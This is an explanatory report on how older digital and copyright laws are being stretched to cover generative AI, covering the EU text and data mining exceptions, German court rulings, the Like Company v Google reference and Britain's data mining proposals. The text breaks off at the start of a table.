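# How existing digital laws have been stretched to cover generative AI

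## How older laws are extended to new technology

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound or video in reply to a request. It became a mass product after the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Hardly any legislature had by then passed a statute for such software, but companies were copying books and web pages to build it and handling personal data in the process. Lawmakers, regulators and judges mostly turned first to existing statutes, which had been written with search engines, social networks, databases and telephones in mind.

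A retrofit extends an existing statute to generative AI through amendment or reinterpretation. An amendment changes the statute's wording. In a reinterpretation, a regulator or court applies the existing wording to something its drafters did not foresee. The statutes in question span more than thirty years.

| Date | Event | What the law does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1991 | US Telephone Consumer Protection Act | Restricts automated and prerecorded phone calls |
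| 1996 | US Section 230 | Shields websites from liability for what other people post |
| 2014 | Britain's copyright exception for data mining | Lets researchers copy works to analyse them for non-commercial ends |
| May 2018 | The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) takes effect | Governs the handling of personal data |
| January 2019 | Japan's copyright exception for data analysis takes effect | Permits copying for purposes other than enjoying the work |
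| April 2019 | EU Copyright in the Single Market Directive | Allows text and data mining (automated analysis that looks for patterns), with an opt-out for rightholders outside scientific research |
| October 2022 | EU Digital Services Act | Puts duties on intermediaries, services that carry, store or find other people's information |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | |
| October 2023 | Britain's Online Safety Act | Makes online services deal with illegal and harmful content |
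| June 2024 | EU AI Act | Regulates AI systems by risk, and also general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and fit into many products |
| 2026 | The EU amends the AI Act | |

EU legislators signed the Digital Services Act six weeks before ChatGPT appeared. The Online Safety Act and the AI Act were still drafts when it was released, so legislators could revise them in response before they became law, which was not possible for the earlier laws in the table.

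### Where old law meets generative AI

Older statutes apply to the collection and copying of training data, the trained model itself, and the output that people receive. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2023) divides this process more finely, into eight linked stages that loop back at the end, because developers can use a model's output as training data.

Developers gather much of their data by scraping, which means running programs that copy the contents of websites. The U.S. Copyright Office, in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025), finds copying at almost every step: downloading the works, moving them between storage systems, converting their formats, making filtered versions, and putting the finished dataset on fast storage for training. The Pile, a well-known dataset, combines 22 sources, including nearly five million biomedical articles and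 a collection of full-length books called Books3. On the Office's reading of American law, deleting the data after training does not affect whether the copying infringed. Scraped pages also contain names and biographies, so data protection law applies as well as copyright.

Training turns the dataset into a model, a very large set of numbers called weights. The weights start out random. The developer's software gives the model an example, measures how far its prediction is from that example, adjusts the weights slightly, and repeats.

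Parties disagree about whether a model's weights contain the works it was trained on. Google told the Copyright Office that a model holds no copy of its training data. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, pointed out that the image model Stable Diffusion takes up 4 gigabytes, while its training images take up around 80,000. A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann (2024) argue in *The Files are in the Computer* that the patterns in a model range from very abstract to very specific, and that a specific enough pattern is the training data. Researchers call this memorisation. One experiment found that the language model GPT-J 6B had memorised at least 1% of the Pile, which holds over 200 million documents. A model's size limits how much it can store, but does not show that a particular picture is absent. When researchers gave an image model the name "Ann Graham Lotz", it returned a near-identical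 copy of a portrait from its training data. The Copyright Office therefore judges each work separately, treating the weights as infringing where they retain substantial protected expression from it.

People usually use a model through a product that adds hidden instructions, filters and often a search function. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system fetches documents and passes them to the model with the user's question, and the model bases its answer on them. The developer may copy the documents into its own database in advance, or the system may query a search engine after receiving the question. If a user asks which show won the top drama prize at the 2024 Emmys, for example, Anthropic's chatbot Claude can write several search queries, receive the full text of articles from CBS, Billboard and others, and answer from those. The EU Intellectual Property Office points out in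 *The Development of Generative Artificial Intelligence from a Copyright Perspective* (2025) that protected works are then used in generation as well as training. RAG also makes a chatbot look much like a search engine, which matters for platform law.

Different companies may control different stages of a model's development and use. Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models, and Perplexity, which sells an AI answer engine, built its Sonar model by training Llama 3 further. A legal duty on "the provider" may therefore apply to a firm that never saw the original training data.

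### Why old wording stops fitting

Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, calls the general difficulty the pacing problem, in which "the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation" (ASU News, *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends*, 2018). The problem arises partly because institutions are slow and partly because legislators write the facts of their own day into the law. In 1958 the US Congress banned any food additive found to cause cancer in animals, on the assumption that carcinogens were rare. Scientists then found that many substances cause cancer in animals at high enough doses. Regulators tried to exempt trivial risks, but courts refused to let them, and Congress did not remove pesticide residues from the ban until 1996.

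In *Recurring Dilemmas*, a study of law and technological change from railways to the internet, Lyria Bennett Moses (2007) doubts that law is always falling behind technology. Most inventions cause no legal trouble; her example is the electric can opener. Trouble comes when a technology makes possible new conduct that existing lawmakers had no reason to think about. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) goes further, arguing that the general tools of the common law, the body of rules that judges have built up case by case, can already govern most new technology, and that hurried statutes entrench established companies. This argument for leaving more to courts is less helpful in data protection, where most of the rules come from statute.

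Legislators usually prepare for new technology by using technology-neutral wording, which describes a function or effect and names no particular technology. For example, a rule might require every car to stop within a set distance instead of requiring ABS brakes. Bennett Moses thinks such wording can make a statute fair to existing technologies but cannot reliably prepare it for future ones.

Lyria Bennett Moses sorts the legal problems that follow an invention into four groups: a need for special laws, uncertainty about how existing rules apply, rules that cover too much or too little, and rules that have become obsolete. When deciding whether to extend a particular statute, it helps to ask which part of its text no longer fits the technology.

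Sometimes the conduct falls outside a statute's scope definition, the clause that sets out which services, acts or persons the statute covers. Bennett Moses imagines a rule that no vehicle may drive through a park, meant to keep the park quiet. A noisy hover car that flies over the grass would not break it. A chatbot can likewise fall outside a statute about services on which users share content with one another.

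New technology can make a legal exception narrower or broader than intended. American courts used to admit a business record without testimony from the person who made it only if it was the original entry or the first permanent copy. Computers constantly update their records and discard the original, so the exception unintentionally left out printouts. By contrast, the rule that workers accept the risks of their job became too broad. It shielded employers from claims, which made some sense while workers were best placed to prevent accidents. Air brakes and automatic couplers put railway companies in a better position to prevent them, but the defence kept protecting the companies until Congress cut it back in 1893. With generative AI, the current dispute is whether an exception for data mining also covers training a model that may compete with the works it was trained on.

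In other cases the statute plainly covers the new service, but the duties it imposes do not suit that service. Carriers normally had to deliver goods to the recipient's premises, which a railway could hardly do. Similarly, a duty to erase someone's data on request is easy to meet for a customer list but very hard to meet for an AI model's weights.

Sometimes the wording of an older law is uncertain, and competent lawyers disagree about what it means. The Illinois Supreme Court once held that railway lines were a form of public thoroughfare and not private property. A later case reached the opposite conclusion, and the railway won both. A similar question today is whether a chatbot's answer is the company's own speech or other people's information.

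How an older law fails to fit a new technology limits the ways to fix the problem. When it is unclear how the law applies, a regulator or judge can settle the question, but neither can easily interpret a rule about driving to cover a hover car.

### Who can extend a statute, and how fast

Amendment by the legislature is the most secure route, because only a later statute can undo it, except where courts may strike down legislation, as they can in the United States and the EU but not, for Acts of Parliament, in Britain. It is usually slow. In the EU, the Commission proposes a law, and the European Parliament and the Council, where national ministers sit, must agree on it. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2024), this took an average of 17 months in the 2019–2024 term for laws agreed at first reading and 39 months for those agreed at second reading. Since 86% were agreed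 at first reading, according to the same service's *Adoption of OLP acts* (2025), the overall average was about 20 months. These figures exclude the time before the Commission makes a proposal. A directive then needs a national law in each member state, and the 2019 copyright directive gave them until June 2021. Getting a subject on to the agenda can take far longer. American courts accepted blood tests as evidence of paternity from the 1930s, but California did not adjust its 1872 presumption that a husband is the father until 1980.

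A legislature can also let a minister, commission or regulator change or fill in a statute's rules later. The American rule on what evidence parties to a lawsuit must hand over once listed items such as papers, books and photographs. In 1970 the Supreme Court, using authority from Congress, added computer data. In the EU, Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, published on EUR-Lex, limits such delegated powers to "non-essential elements" of a law. The Commission drafts the change, and Parliament and Council then have two months, which they can extend, to block it, according to the Council of the European Union's *Implementing and delegated acts*. Either body can also withdraw the power. Delegated powers suit changes to a threshold or a list, but whether a law covers chatbots at all will often count as an essential element, which the Commission cannot change this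 way.

Some Acts give British ministers more room to change the law. The Institute for Government's *Secondary legislation* describes "Henry VIII" powers, which some Acts contain, as allowing ministers to amend or repeal Acts of Parliament. Some Acts also let urgent rules take effect at once. Such rules receive weaker scrutiny because Parliament can almost never amend them, only accept or reject them, the Hansard Society notes. However, the society's *Delegated legislation frequently asked questions* explains that courts can review these rules, which they cannot do with an Act.

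Regulators can act without a legislative vote by issuing a decision, which binds the company it names, or guidance, which gives the regulator's view of what a law requires and does not bind courts. Bennett Moses expects expert agencies to update rules faster than legislatures do, but only within their jurisdiction, and when two agencies regulate the same technology, neither can settle a conflict between them. Guidance is also easy to undo, because the regulator can withdraw it and a court can ignore it. In 1995 the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law wrote in its manual that the Americans with Disabilities Act protected people whose genes merely predisposed them to disease. The Supreme Court later read the Act's present-tense verb "limits" as excluding potential disabilities, and Congress had to pass a separate statute on genetic discrimination in 2008.

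American agencies have since lost a further advantage that Bennett Moses counted on, the *Chevron* doctrine, under which courts deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court abandoned it in June 2024. In the EU, a company can challenge a Commission decision before the General Court, where cases took 16 months on average, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judicial statistics 2025* (2026). Appeals took another 15.1 months, so a full challenge can last more than two and a half years, though the decision normally stays in force meanwhile.

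Courts act only when somebody sues, and they decide only the dispute before them. National judges who are unsure about an EU law can refer the question to the Court of Justice, whose answer guides courts across the Union. The Court took 16.9 months on average to answer in 2025, in addition to the time cases spent in national courts. A ruling usually declares what the law meant all along, so it can apply to past conduct, unlike most amendments. Judges who consider a rule's purpose can extend it a long way. Many American courts, for example, admitted the computer printouts described above without waiting for a legislature to act. A higher court can reverse a ruling, and a legislature that disagrees with it can amend the law.

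### Four tests of a retrofit

The first thing to check is whether the extended statute covers the conduct that caused the concern, at the stage where it happens. A rule on output, for example, does not address copying that finished two years earlier. A statute's coverage can also shrink as technology changes. Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act in 1992 so that copyright owners would be paid for digital copying, but tied it to the equipment of the day, essentially digital tape. When copying moved to the internet, the payments did not cover it.

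Speed means the time from when the new conduct first appears to when a company faces a penalty for ignoring the rule. Issuing a press release or guidance does not end that period, although a cautious company may follow guidance long before anyone can force it to.

An extension of an older law must also survive challenge in court or in the legislature. The genetic discrimination manual covered the right conduct early but did not survive challenge. An extension that nobody has contested is a weaker success than one a high court has upheld, because it may not have burdened anyone enough to make them sue.

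Behaviour is the hardest of the four to judge. Companies also change their products for commercial reasons, and they may withdraw a service from a country instead of altering it. The best evidence is a change that a company made in only one jurisdiction, soon after the rule began to apply to it there.

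## The EU's 2019 data mining exception and AI training

Article 2 of the EU's 2001 copyright directive, usually called the InfoSoc Directive, gives authors and other rightholders control over every reproduction of their work, "temporary or permanent", made "by any means and in any form". Software must copy a text to analyse it, so this right covers even a program that only counts words. In 2009 the Court of Justice considered the case of Infopaq, a Danish press-monitoring company that scanned newspapers, searched them for terms its customers had chosen, and printed each term with the five words on either side. The court held that even an eleven-word extract could be a reproduction that needed permission.

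In April 2019 the EU eased the ban with the Directive on Copyright in the Digital Single Market, which contains two exceptions for text and data mining (TDM). Neither mentions AI training. Developers, several judges and EU legislators have still come to treat the second exception, whose wording has not changed, as the main legal basis for training models in Europe.

### What the 2019 directive allows

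Article 2(2) defines TDM as any "automated analytical technique" that examines digital text and data to produce information, such as patterns, trends and correlations. The two exceptions share this definition and differ mainly in who may use them and whether a rightholder can refuse.

| | Article 3 | Article 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who may copy | Research organisations, libraries, museums and archives | Anyone, including companies |
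| For what purpose | Scientific research | Any |
| Condition of access | The miner has lawful access | The work is lawfully accessible |
| Can the rightholder refuse? | No, and a contract cannot override the exception | Yes, by an express reservation |
| How long copies may be kept | For research, including checking results, in secure storage | As long as the mining requires |

An institute does not qualify under Article 3 if a company has decisive influence over it and gets preferential access to its results. To opt out under Article 4(3), a rightholder must reserve the work expressly and "in an appropriate manner", such as by machine-readable means for material on the open web. Recital 18, part of the directive's explanatory preamble, gives metadata and a website's terms and conditions as examples of such means. Lawyers have argued ever since about whether a reservation written in ordinary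 prose is machine-readable.

Both exceptions permit only copying. A company that relies on Article 4 to copy a novel may not then show the novel to the public. Both are also subject to the three-step test, an older rule from international copyright treaties. Under this test, an exception may apply only in certain special cases, may not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work, and may not unreasonably prejudice the rightholder's legitimate interests.

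Article 15 of the same directive gave press publishers a new right, separate from the journalists' copyright. For two years from the January after publication, online services need a publisher's permission to copy its press publications or make them available online. Links and very short extracts are exempt. Article 4's data mining exception also applies to this right.

The Commission's 2016 proposal contained only the research exception. Parliament and the Council added Article 4 during the negotiations because firms were also mining data and faced the same legal uncertainty. Recital 18 lists government services, complex business decisions and the development of new applications or technologies among the uses of data mining. Most people in that debate expected data mining to produce findings, such as a link between a gene and a disease or a measure of how customers felt about a brand. OpenAI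 had announced GPT-2, an early text generator, two months before the directive was adopted, but few people outside the field had noticed.

The wording of Article 2(2) gives a strong argument that training counts as text and data mining. Its open-ended list of the kinds of information that mining can produce includes "correlations", and a trained model's weights capture statistical relations among words. The opposing argument is that developers train language models to write, and what the models write may compete with the material the developers copied. Legislators who expected mining to produce facts might have set different terms had they expected prose. *Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law* (2025) adds that training may involve reproduction, while releasing a chatbot's output may trigger the separate right of communication to the public, which Article 4 does not cover.

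### The AI Act and the opt-out in practice

The AI Act of June 2024 indirectly settled part of this argument. Article 53(1)(c) requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and, in particular, for finding and respecting reservations under Article 4(3) of the 2019 directive. This duty makes little sense unless building a model involves data mining as the directive defines it, so legislators endorsed that reading of the directive without amending it. But the Court of Justice has the last word on what the directive means, and Article 53 would still make sense if collecting the data counted as mining and storing works in the finished model did not.

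Article 53 of the AI Act changed who can enforce the opt-out. Before it, a photographer who thought a developer had ignored her reservation could only sue. The Act as adopted gave the Commission power to fine model providers from August 2026. According to recital 106, the duty to have a copyright policy covers any model on the EU market, wherever the provider trained it. This matters because copyright applies country by country and much training takes place in the United States. But Article 53 regulates the provider's policy, so a fine would not compensate the photographer.

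In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that spells out what such a policy should contain. Under its copyright chapter, signatories must not let their crawlers get around paywalls or visit sites that European courts or authorities have identified as persistently infringing copyright on a commercial scale. They must also obey robots.txt and other widely used machine-readable signals, take reasonable steps to stop their models from producing infringing output, and name a contact for complaints. The chapter encourages companies that run a search engine to ensure that a publisher's reservation does not harm its search listing. Google and OpenAI signed the code, and Meta refused.

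The usual way to opt out is robots.txt, a plain text file at the root of a website that lists which crawlers should stay away from which pages. It has existed since 1994, and compliance is voluntary. A publisher that wants to stay out of OpenAI's training data disallows OpenAI's training crawler by name. For Google, the publisher disallows "Google-Extended", an instruction not to use pages fetched by Google's ordinary crawler to develop Gemini, its chatbot and family of models. Google states that this has no effect on a site's place in search results. Because each company uses its own names, a publisher has had to keep up with a growing list. Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, reports that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft now intend to honour a shared robots.txt signal, though it covers only training, not live retrieval by chatbots.

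### How German courts have read the exception

Germany put the two exceptions into its Copyright Act as Sections 60d (research) and 44b (everyone else). Robert Kneschke, a German photographer, brought the first important case on them after finding one of his pictures in LAION-5B, a free dataset of nearly six billion image links with descriptions. LAION, the Hamburg non-profit that compiled it, had used software to download each image, compare it with its description, and keep the link if the two matched. The software downloaded Kneschke's picture from the website of a photo agency whose terms of use forbade automated access.

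The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed his claim in September 2024. It reasoned that comparing a picture with a caption was analysis aimed at finding a correlation, and that compiling a dataset could count as scientific research even though the findings would come later. LAION also gave the dataset away, and the court held that companies' use of it made no difference. The judges did not need to decide whether the agency's terms validly opted out of the general exception, but they leaned towards accepting a reservation in ordinary language because modern AI can read it.

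The Hanseatic Higher Regional Court rejected Kneschke's appeal in December 2025, finding that both exceptions protected LAION. It took a stricter view of the opt-out, holding that Kneschke had not shown that software in 2021, when LAION made the copy, could reliably process a reservation written in prose. On this approach, the same wording might not be effective against a copy made in 2021 but might be against one made in 2026. The court allowed a further appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. The ruling helps developers, but it leaves the later stages open because LAION had only compiled a dataset and did not train a model.

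GEMA, the society that collects licence fees for German songwriters, sued OpenAI over nine well-known songs whose lyrics ChatGPT would reproduce in reply to simple requests. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court found largely for GEMA. It accepted that the data mining exception applies to language models in principle and covers copying works into a training dataset. But it treated the lyrics memorised in the models' weights as separate reproductions, which the exception did not cover. It reasoned that data mining does not require a lasting copy of the work in the product, and that such a copy reduces songwriters' ability to earn from their songs. The court also held OpenAI responsible for the output, rather than the user who typed the request. The judgment was not final when delivered, and appeals go to the Higher Regional Court in Munich.

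The Hamburg and Munich rulings are compatible. Both allow copying for analysis, and the Munich ruling adds that the exception no longer applies when the analysis leaves a recoverable copy. Developers can comply by making their models memorise less, though no existing method eliminates memorisation.

### Like Company v Google

National courts cannot give the final interpretation of an EU directive, and in 2025 a Hungarian court referred the issue to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). Like Company runs several Hungarian websites, including a free, advertising-funded news site about Lake Balaton. It claims that Google's chatbot, first called Bard and then Gemini, infringed its rights between 13 June 2023 and 31 May 2024. According to the CJEU's *Summary of the request for a preliminary ruling* (2025), the dispute concerns chatbot answers partly identical to the content of a publisher's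 website.

The main example in the case file is a July 2023 report on the Balaton site that a singer called Kozsó dreamed of bringing freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at the lake. A user later asked Gemini to summarise the article. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) recounts that Gemini described a pool 25 metres long on the Tihany peninsula and critics who feared for the animals and the environment. None of this was in the article. *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market* (Bonadio et al., 2026) describes the same answer as an accurate summary, which is hard to reconcile with the account in the court papers. The difference matters legally because an answer that invents much of its content copies less of the original.

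According to the Irish law firm William Fry, Like Company argued that Google systematically copied its articles for training and that Gemini's answers replaced visits to its site. The company also argued that the data mining exception did not apply because the copying caused economic harm and served no scientific purpose. The point about scientific purpose was weak because Article 4 is not limited to science. Google denied that Gemini stores or retrieves copies of articles.

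The Hungarian court put four questions to the Court of Justice, two about AI training and two about AI-generated answers. Many copyright scholars thought the case was poorly suited to settling such large issues. Mezei, Kretschmer and colleagues (2026), in *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling*, called its facts unclear and urged the judges to be cautious. The Grand Chamber, which hears the Court's most important cases, held its hearing on 10 March 2026. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, an independent adviser who proposes a solution before the judges deliberate, delivered his opinion on 3 November.

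#### Why he set the training questions aside

Szpunar advises the Court to declare both training questions inadmissible because he considers them hypothetical, and the Court answers only questions that bear on a real dispute. He finds nothing to support the assumption that Google used Like Company's articles to train Gemini. Like Company also confirmed at the hearing that it claims only the press publishers' right, not copyright. That right covers the "online use" of press publications, and in Szpunar's view training is not an online use, so even proof that Google had trained on the articles would not have helped the company.

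He answered the questions anyway, for completeness. In the introduction to his *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), he warns that on these hypothetical matters he will "sometimes express a provisional view only" and may refine it in later cases. He first considers whether EU law can protect works against training that takes place outside the Union. He then examines the preparatory stages, the training itself and the finished model in turn, and concludes that training involves reproduction, so a developer needs permission or an exception.

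Szpunar concludes from the wording, context and purpose of Article 4 that it generally covers training. Cornelißen sets out two conditions. Developers must have lawful access to the works, so they may not gather them from obviously illegal sources, such as pirate sites and shadow libraries, or get around technical protection. They must also respect opt-outs. Szpunar accepts opt-outs made through robots.txt and Google-Extended, and thinks a website's terms of use could also suffice if current crawlers reliably understand them. His test for terms of use is close to the one in the Hamburg appeal ruling, which also depended on the technology, but five years of progress in language models have made it much easier for publishers to meet.

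He finds that the three-step test does not require a narrower reading, because training is a special case, does not conflict with the normal exploitation of works, and does not unreasonably prejudice rightholders. The last two findings are the contestable ones, since he accepts that a market in training licences already exists and that free training would reduce licensing revenue. Thibault Schrepel, a competition law scholar, indexed the opinion's factual premises for *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes* (2026). His index also includes considerations that support the two findings, namely that copyright does not protect authors against competition as such and that licensing works one by one would carry considerable transaction costs.

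Whether lost licence fees are part of a work's "normal exploitation" depends partly on whether the law entitles the author to charge them, a circularity that no court can entirely avoid. Article 4 offers a way out, because a rightholder who wants to sell training licences can first reserve the work. This defence of the exception depends on how well the opt-out works.

#### When an answer infringes

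Szpunar gives most weight to the questions about Gemini's answers. Gemini uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which Google calls grounding, to answer questions about the news. He considers this an online use of press publications, so Article 15 applies. But the right protects a publication's form of expression, not the facts it reports. *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), the CJEU's press release on the opinion, explains that the right is meant to protect the publisher's investment, not to grant a monopoly on the news.

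A chatbot provider's copying of an article can infringe if the provider accesses the page unlawfully, in particular by getting around a paywall or another effective technical barrier to reading or scraping it. It can also infringe if the chatbot's answer recognisably reuses the article's form of expression, to the point where the user no longer needs the original, because the answer is then a reproduction. When such answers appear systematically in response to relevant questions, the provider also, as a rule, makes the article available to the public, which is a separate infringement. If an answer only reports facts from the article, the publisher has no claim under Article 15.

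The provider is liable where this use is inherent in its business model, or where it has not taken appropriate measures to prevent it credibly and effectively, though Szpunar does not list those measures. He also rejects Google's argument that a publisher who leaves articles open on the web silently agrees to their reuse by chatbots. But he sides with Google on the dolphin summary, because the answer does not appear to meet the test for infringement and Google seems to have put appropriate measures in place.

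The test of whether the reader can do without the original is in tension with the freedom to report facts. Many people read a local news story only to find out what happened, and a two-sentence answer in entirely new words is all they need. Szpunar's test does not protect the publisher from losing these readers, because it also requires the answer to contain recognisable expression from the original. Most of Like Company's complaint about lost visits concerns this kind of loss.

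#### What binds the Court

The opinion does not bind the Court. AFP's *la justice européenne appelée à trancher sur les atteintes à la presse* (2026) reported that the judges usually follow their advocates general and that a judgment should come within about six months. Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs* still listed the case as under deliberation on 27 November 2026. Google welcomed the opinion as recognition that EU law permits training on publicly available information. If the Court agrees with Szpunar that the training questions are inadmissible, it would not have to address training, and support for that position would rest on one adviser's provisional view, the German rulings and the assumption in the AI Act.

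### One news article, from scraping to answer

Suppose an Irish local news site publishes a free-to-read article on 2 March 2026. It reports that the ferry to a nearby island will stop running in June for €3 million of repairs, and it opens with a portrait of the ferryman eating breakfast alone in his wheelhouse.

In April an AI company's crawler downloads the page from the site, and the company stores the text in a dataset. Both acts are reproductions, and Article 4 covers them if the site has not opted out. If the site's robots.txt had barred that crawler, the company would need a licence. If the only opt-out were a sentence in the site's terms of use, the outcome would depend on whether crawlers in 2026 could reliably interpret it. A university compiling the same dataset for research could rely on Article 3 and disregard the opt-out, but a company that later copied the dataset would need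 its own legal basis.

In May the company trains its model. In Szpunar's provisional view, the exception covers this step too. One article among many millions will probably leave no recoverable trace. But if other sites have reprinted it hundreds of times, the model may be able to reproduce the opening paragraph, and under the Munich ruling the company then has an infringing copy in its weights. In June the editor blocks the crawler. The block works for future crawling, but Article 4 has no rule for removing what a model has already learned.

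In July a user asks the chatbot why the ferry is not running. The system runs a search, fetches the article again and builds an answer from it. This is a new use of the article, and the publisher's right under Article 15 lasts until the end of 2028. The sentence "The ferry is out of service for repairs costing €3 million" does not infringe, because it conveys only facts. An answer that starts with the ferryman at breakfast and follows the article scene by scene in lightly altered words would infringe, and if the chatbot regularly answered like that, the company would also be making the article available to the public. If the site had since added a paywall and the system had bypassed it, the copying could infringe even if the answer were one sentence long.

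The reporter who wrote the profile also holds copyright in it, unless she has assigned that copyright to the publisher. Copyright lasts until seventy years after her death, so the text does not become free to copy when the publisher's two-year right expires.

### Weak opt-outs, missing payment and bargaining power

The legal theory depends on rightholders being able to refuse, but critics doubt that refusal works. A robots.txt file governs only the site that hosts it. Kneschke could not write the file for his agency's website, and the editor in the example cannot write it for sites that repost her articles. Small publishers must also know that the file exists and keep it up to date. Even when a reservation is correct, violations are hard to prove. Like Company's claim about training failed partly because it could not show that Google had trained on its articles.

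Szpunar's answer to the last problem is the AI Act, which requires model providers to publish a summary of their training data. This is a partial answer at best, because the Commission's template asks large providers to name only the top tenth of the domains they scraped, by amount of content, so a site about one Hungarian lake may never appear. The law could instead presume that a developer used a work unless the developer proves otherwise. *The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), a policy brief funded by Meta, lists such a presumption among the major barriers to data access. Biga defends the opt-out as a compromise between licensing every item and allowing unrestricted mining, but he too says it can succeed only with standard machine-readable reservations and clear criteria for when they are valid. The shared robots.txt signal partly meets these conditions for training on websites, but books,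 songs and photographs that circulate away from their owner's site need a signal attached to the work itself.

A separate complaint is that Article 4 lets authors opt out but requires developers to pay nothing to those who don't. Biga replies that easier access for developers always reduces the direct benefits to data owners, and that copyright still protects creators against infringing output. The first point is fair, but it does not settle where legislators should draw the line. The second offers little to an author whose style and subject a model has learned without reproducing any particular passage.

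The EU has more room to arrange payment for press publishers than it first appears. SCL's *Advocate General delivers Opinion on fair compensation* reports that Szpunar argued in an earlier case about Italy that the press publishers' right exists to secure them a fair share of the revenue that online services make. The CJEU's *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation* (2026) summarises his opinion of 19 November 2026 on a Belgian law that Google, Meta, Spotify and others are challenging. In his view, a member state may set up negotiations between publishers and online services, supervised by an authority, and may make the services disclose the information needed to set a price. Publishers must stay free to refuse permission or grant it for free, and neither side can be forced into a contract. Szpunar relies on the Court's judgment of 12 May 2026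 in the Italian case.

Such negotiations could help the Irish site get paid for chatbot answers, but not for training, if Szpunar is right that training is not an online use. Novelists and illustrators do not have the press publishers' right.

Szpunar writes that his interpretation leaves publishers "in a strong bargaining position", because chatbots need press articles to answer questions about the news accurately. Schrepel disputes this, pointing out that eight paragraphs earlier Szpunar notes that the same Google bots gather pages for both search and the chatbot, so blocking them may affect how a site appears in search results. A publisher that refuses therefore risks losing readers who come through search, while Google can base its answer on another site. Schrepel counted 34 premises about the market in the opinion, 18 of them without a source. Szpunar also cites none of the five competition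 authorities that have examined relations between publishers and Google since 2020, nor the Commission's investigation into the same conduct, which had begun eleven months before he wrote.

Schrepel concedes that lacking a source does not make a premise wrong. One could also reply that copyright law defines the right, and that competition law exists to deal with a dominant buyer. Google says that publishers have many controls over the use of their content. These replies work better for training than for retrieval. A publisher can refuse training through Google-Extended, or through the new shared signal, without taking its pages out of search, so it loses little by refusing. For answers drawn from live pages, Szpunar rejects implied consent because publishers can lose a lot by blocking the bots, and that potential loss also weakens the bargaining position he credits them with. The code of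 practice only encourages search companies not to penalise publishers for reserving their rights, and it covers only reservations from data mining. Schrepel has the stronger argument on retrieval.

### Where the review of the directive stands

Article 30 requires the Commission to review the directive no earlier than 7 June 2026 and then report to Parliament and the Council. That date has passed, and Szpunar still relied on the 2019 text of Articles 3 and 4 in his November opinion. The Commission has so far focused on making the existing opt-out usable. In December 2025 it opened a consultation on which machine-readable protocols model providers should have to honour under the AI Act.

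In March 2026, Parliament passed a resolution, which does not bind the Commission, calling for fuller disclosure of the works that developers use and fair payment to the people who made them. This would probably require an amendment. If the Commission proposed one at the start of 2027 and it took the recent average of about 20 months to agree, Parliament and the Council would reach a deal in the autumn of 2028. If member states then had as long to implement it as they had for the 2019 directive, new rules on training would take effect in national law around the end of 2030, eight years after ChatGPT's release.

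## Data mining exceptions in Britain and Japan

Britain left the EU before the deadline for implementing the 2019 copyright directive, and its government chose not to adopt the directive's data mining exceptions. Britain's own exception, section 29A of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, covers only non-commercial research. Since 2022 ministers have twice proposed letting commercial AI developers mine copyrighted works, but backed away each time after protests from authors, musicians and publishers. Japan's 2018 exception covered commercial training, so when generative AI arrived, officials only had to clarify the exception's limits.

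### What section 29A allows

Ministers added section 29A to the *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988* in 2014, three years after Ian Hargreaves warned in an independent review that copyright was keeping researchers from mining medical journals. The section lets a person with lawful access to a work copy it for "computational analysis", provided the sole purpose is non-commercial research. The copy must come with an acknowledgement of its source unless that is impracticable. Without permission, the researcher may not use the copy for anything else or pass it on, but a publisher cannot forbid the mining by contract.

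British ministers limited the data mining exception to non-commercial research because the EU's 2001 copyright directive, which then bound Britain, did not allow broader research exceptions. They introduced it through regulations under a power to implement EU law, which required only Parliament's approval rather than a new Act. That power ended with Brexit, so widening the exception today would probably require an Act.

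In Britain, a university chemist whose library subscribes to a journal may download ten thousand articles and run software over them to look for a drug's side effects. A pharmaceutical company with the same subscription needs the publisher's permission to do this, as does a company that wants to train a commercial chatbot. The rule is harder to apply to models that are developed in a university and later used in a product. RELX, which publishes journals and sells analytical tools, asked the government to state clearly that a researcher must obtain licences before commercialising such a model.

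Some developers also cite section 28A, which allows temporary copies such as those in a web browser's cache. The copies must be transient or incidental and must have no economic significance of their own. A training dataset that a company keeps on its servers for months does not easily fit that description.

### The plan of 2022

In June 2022 the British government announced in a press release, *Artificial Intelligence and IP*, that it would amend the law to let anyone with lawful access to a work mine it without further permission from the copyright owner. The exception would cover commercial mining, and rightholders could not opt out. They could still charge for access, for example through a subscription, but not again for the analysis.

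The consultation behind this plan closed in January 2022, almost eleven months before ChatGPT appeared, and few people took part. According to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *The UK government moves forward with a text and data mining exception* (2022), the government published responses from 61 participants, including trade associations, academics and libraries.

By the end of 2022 anyone could generate a picture or a page of prose from a typed request, and the creative industries could see how the proposed exception might be used. A House of Lords committee urged ministers in January 2023 to pause the plan, and on 1 February the minister George Freeman told MPs that the government would not proceed. Ministers then asked the AI and creative industries to agree a voluntary code of practice, but by February 2024 the talks had failed and the law had not changed. The law firm Bristows wrote in *The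 text and data mining copyright exception in the UK* (2023) that it was fair to say Britain was at a competitive disadvantage in data mining compared with some other countries.

### The opt-out proposal of December 2024

The Labour government elected in 2024 proposed a compromise modelled on the EU's opt-out. This was its preferred option of the four in a consultation that ran from 17 December 2024 to 25 February 2025. The consultation received 11,520 responses, most of them through an online survey.

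| Option | Support in the online survey | Support including emails |
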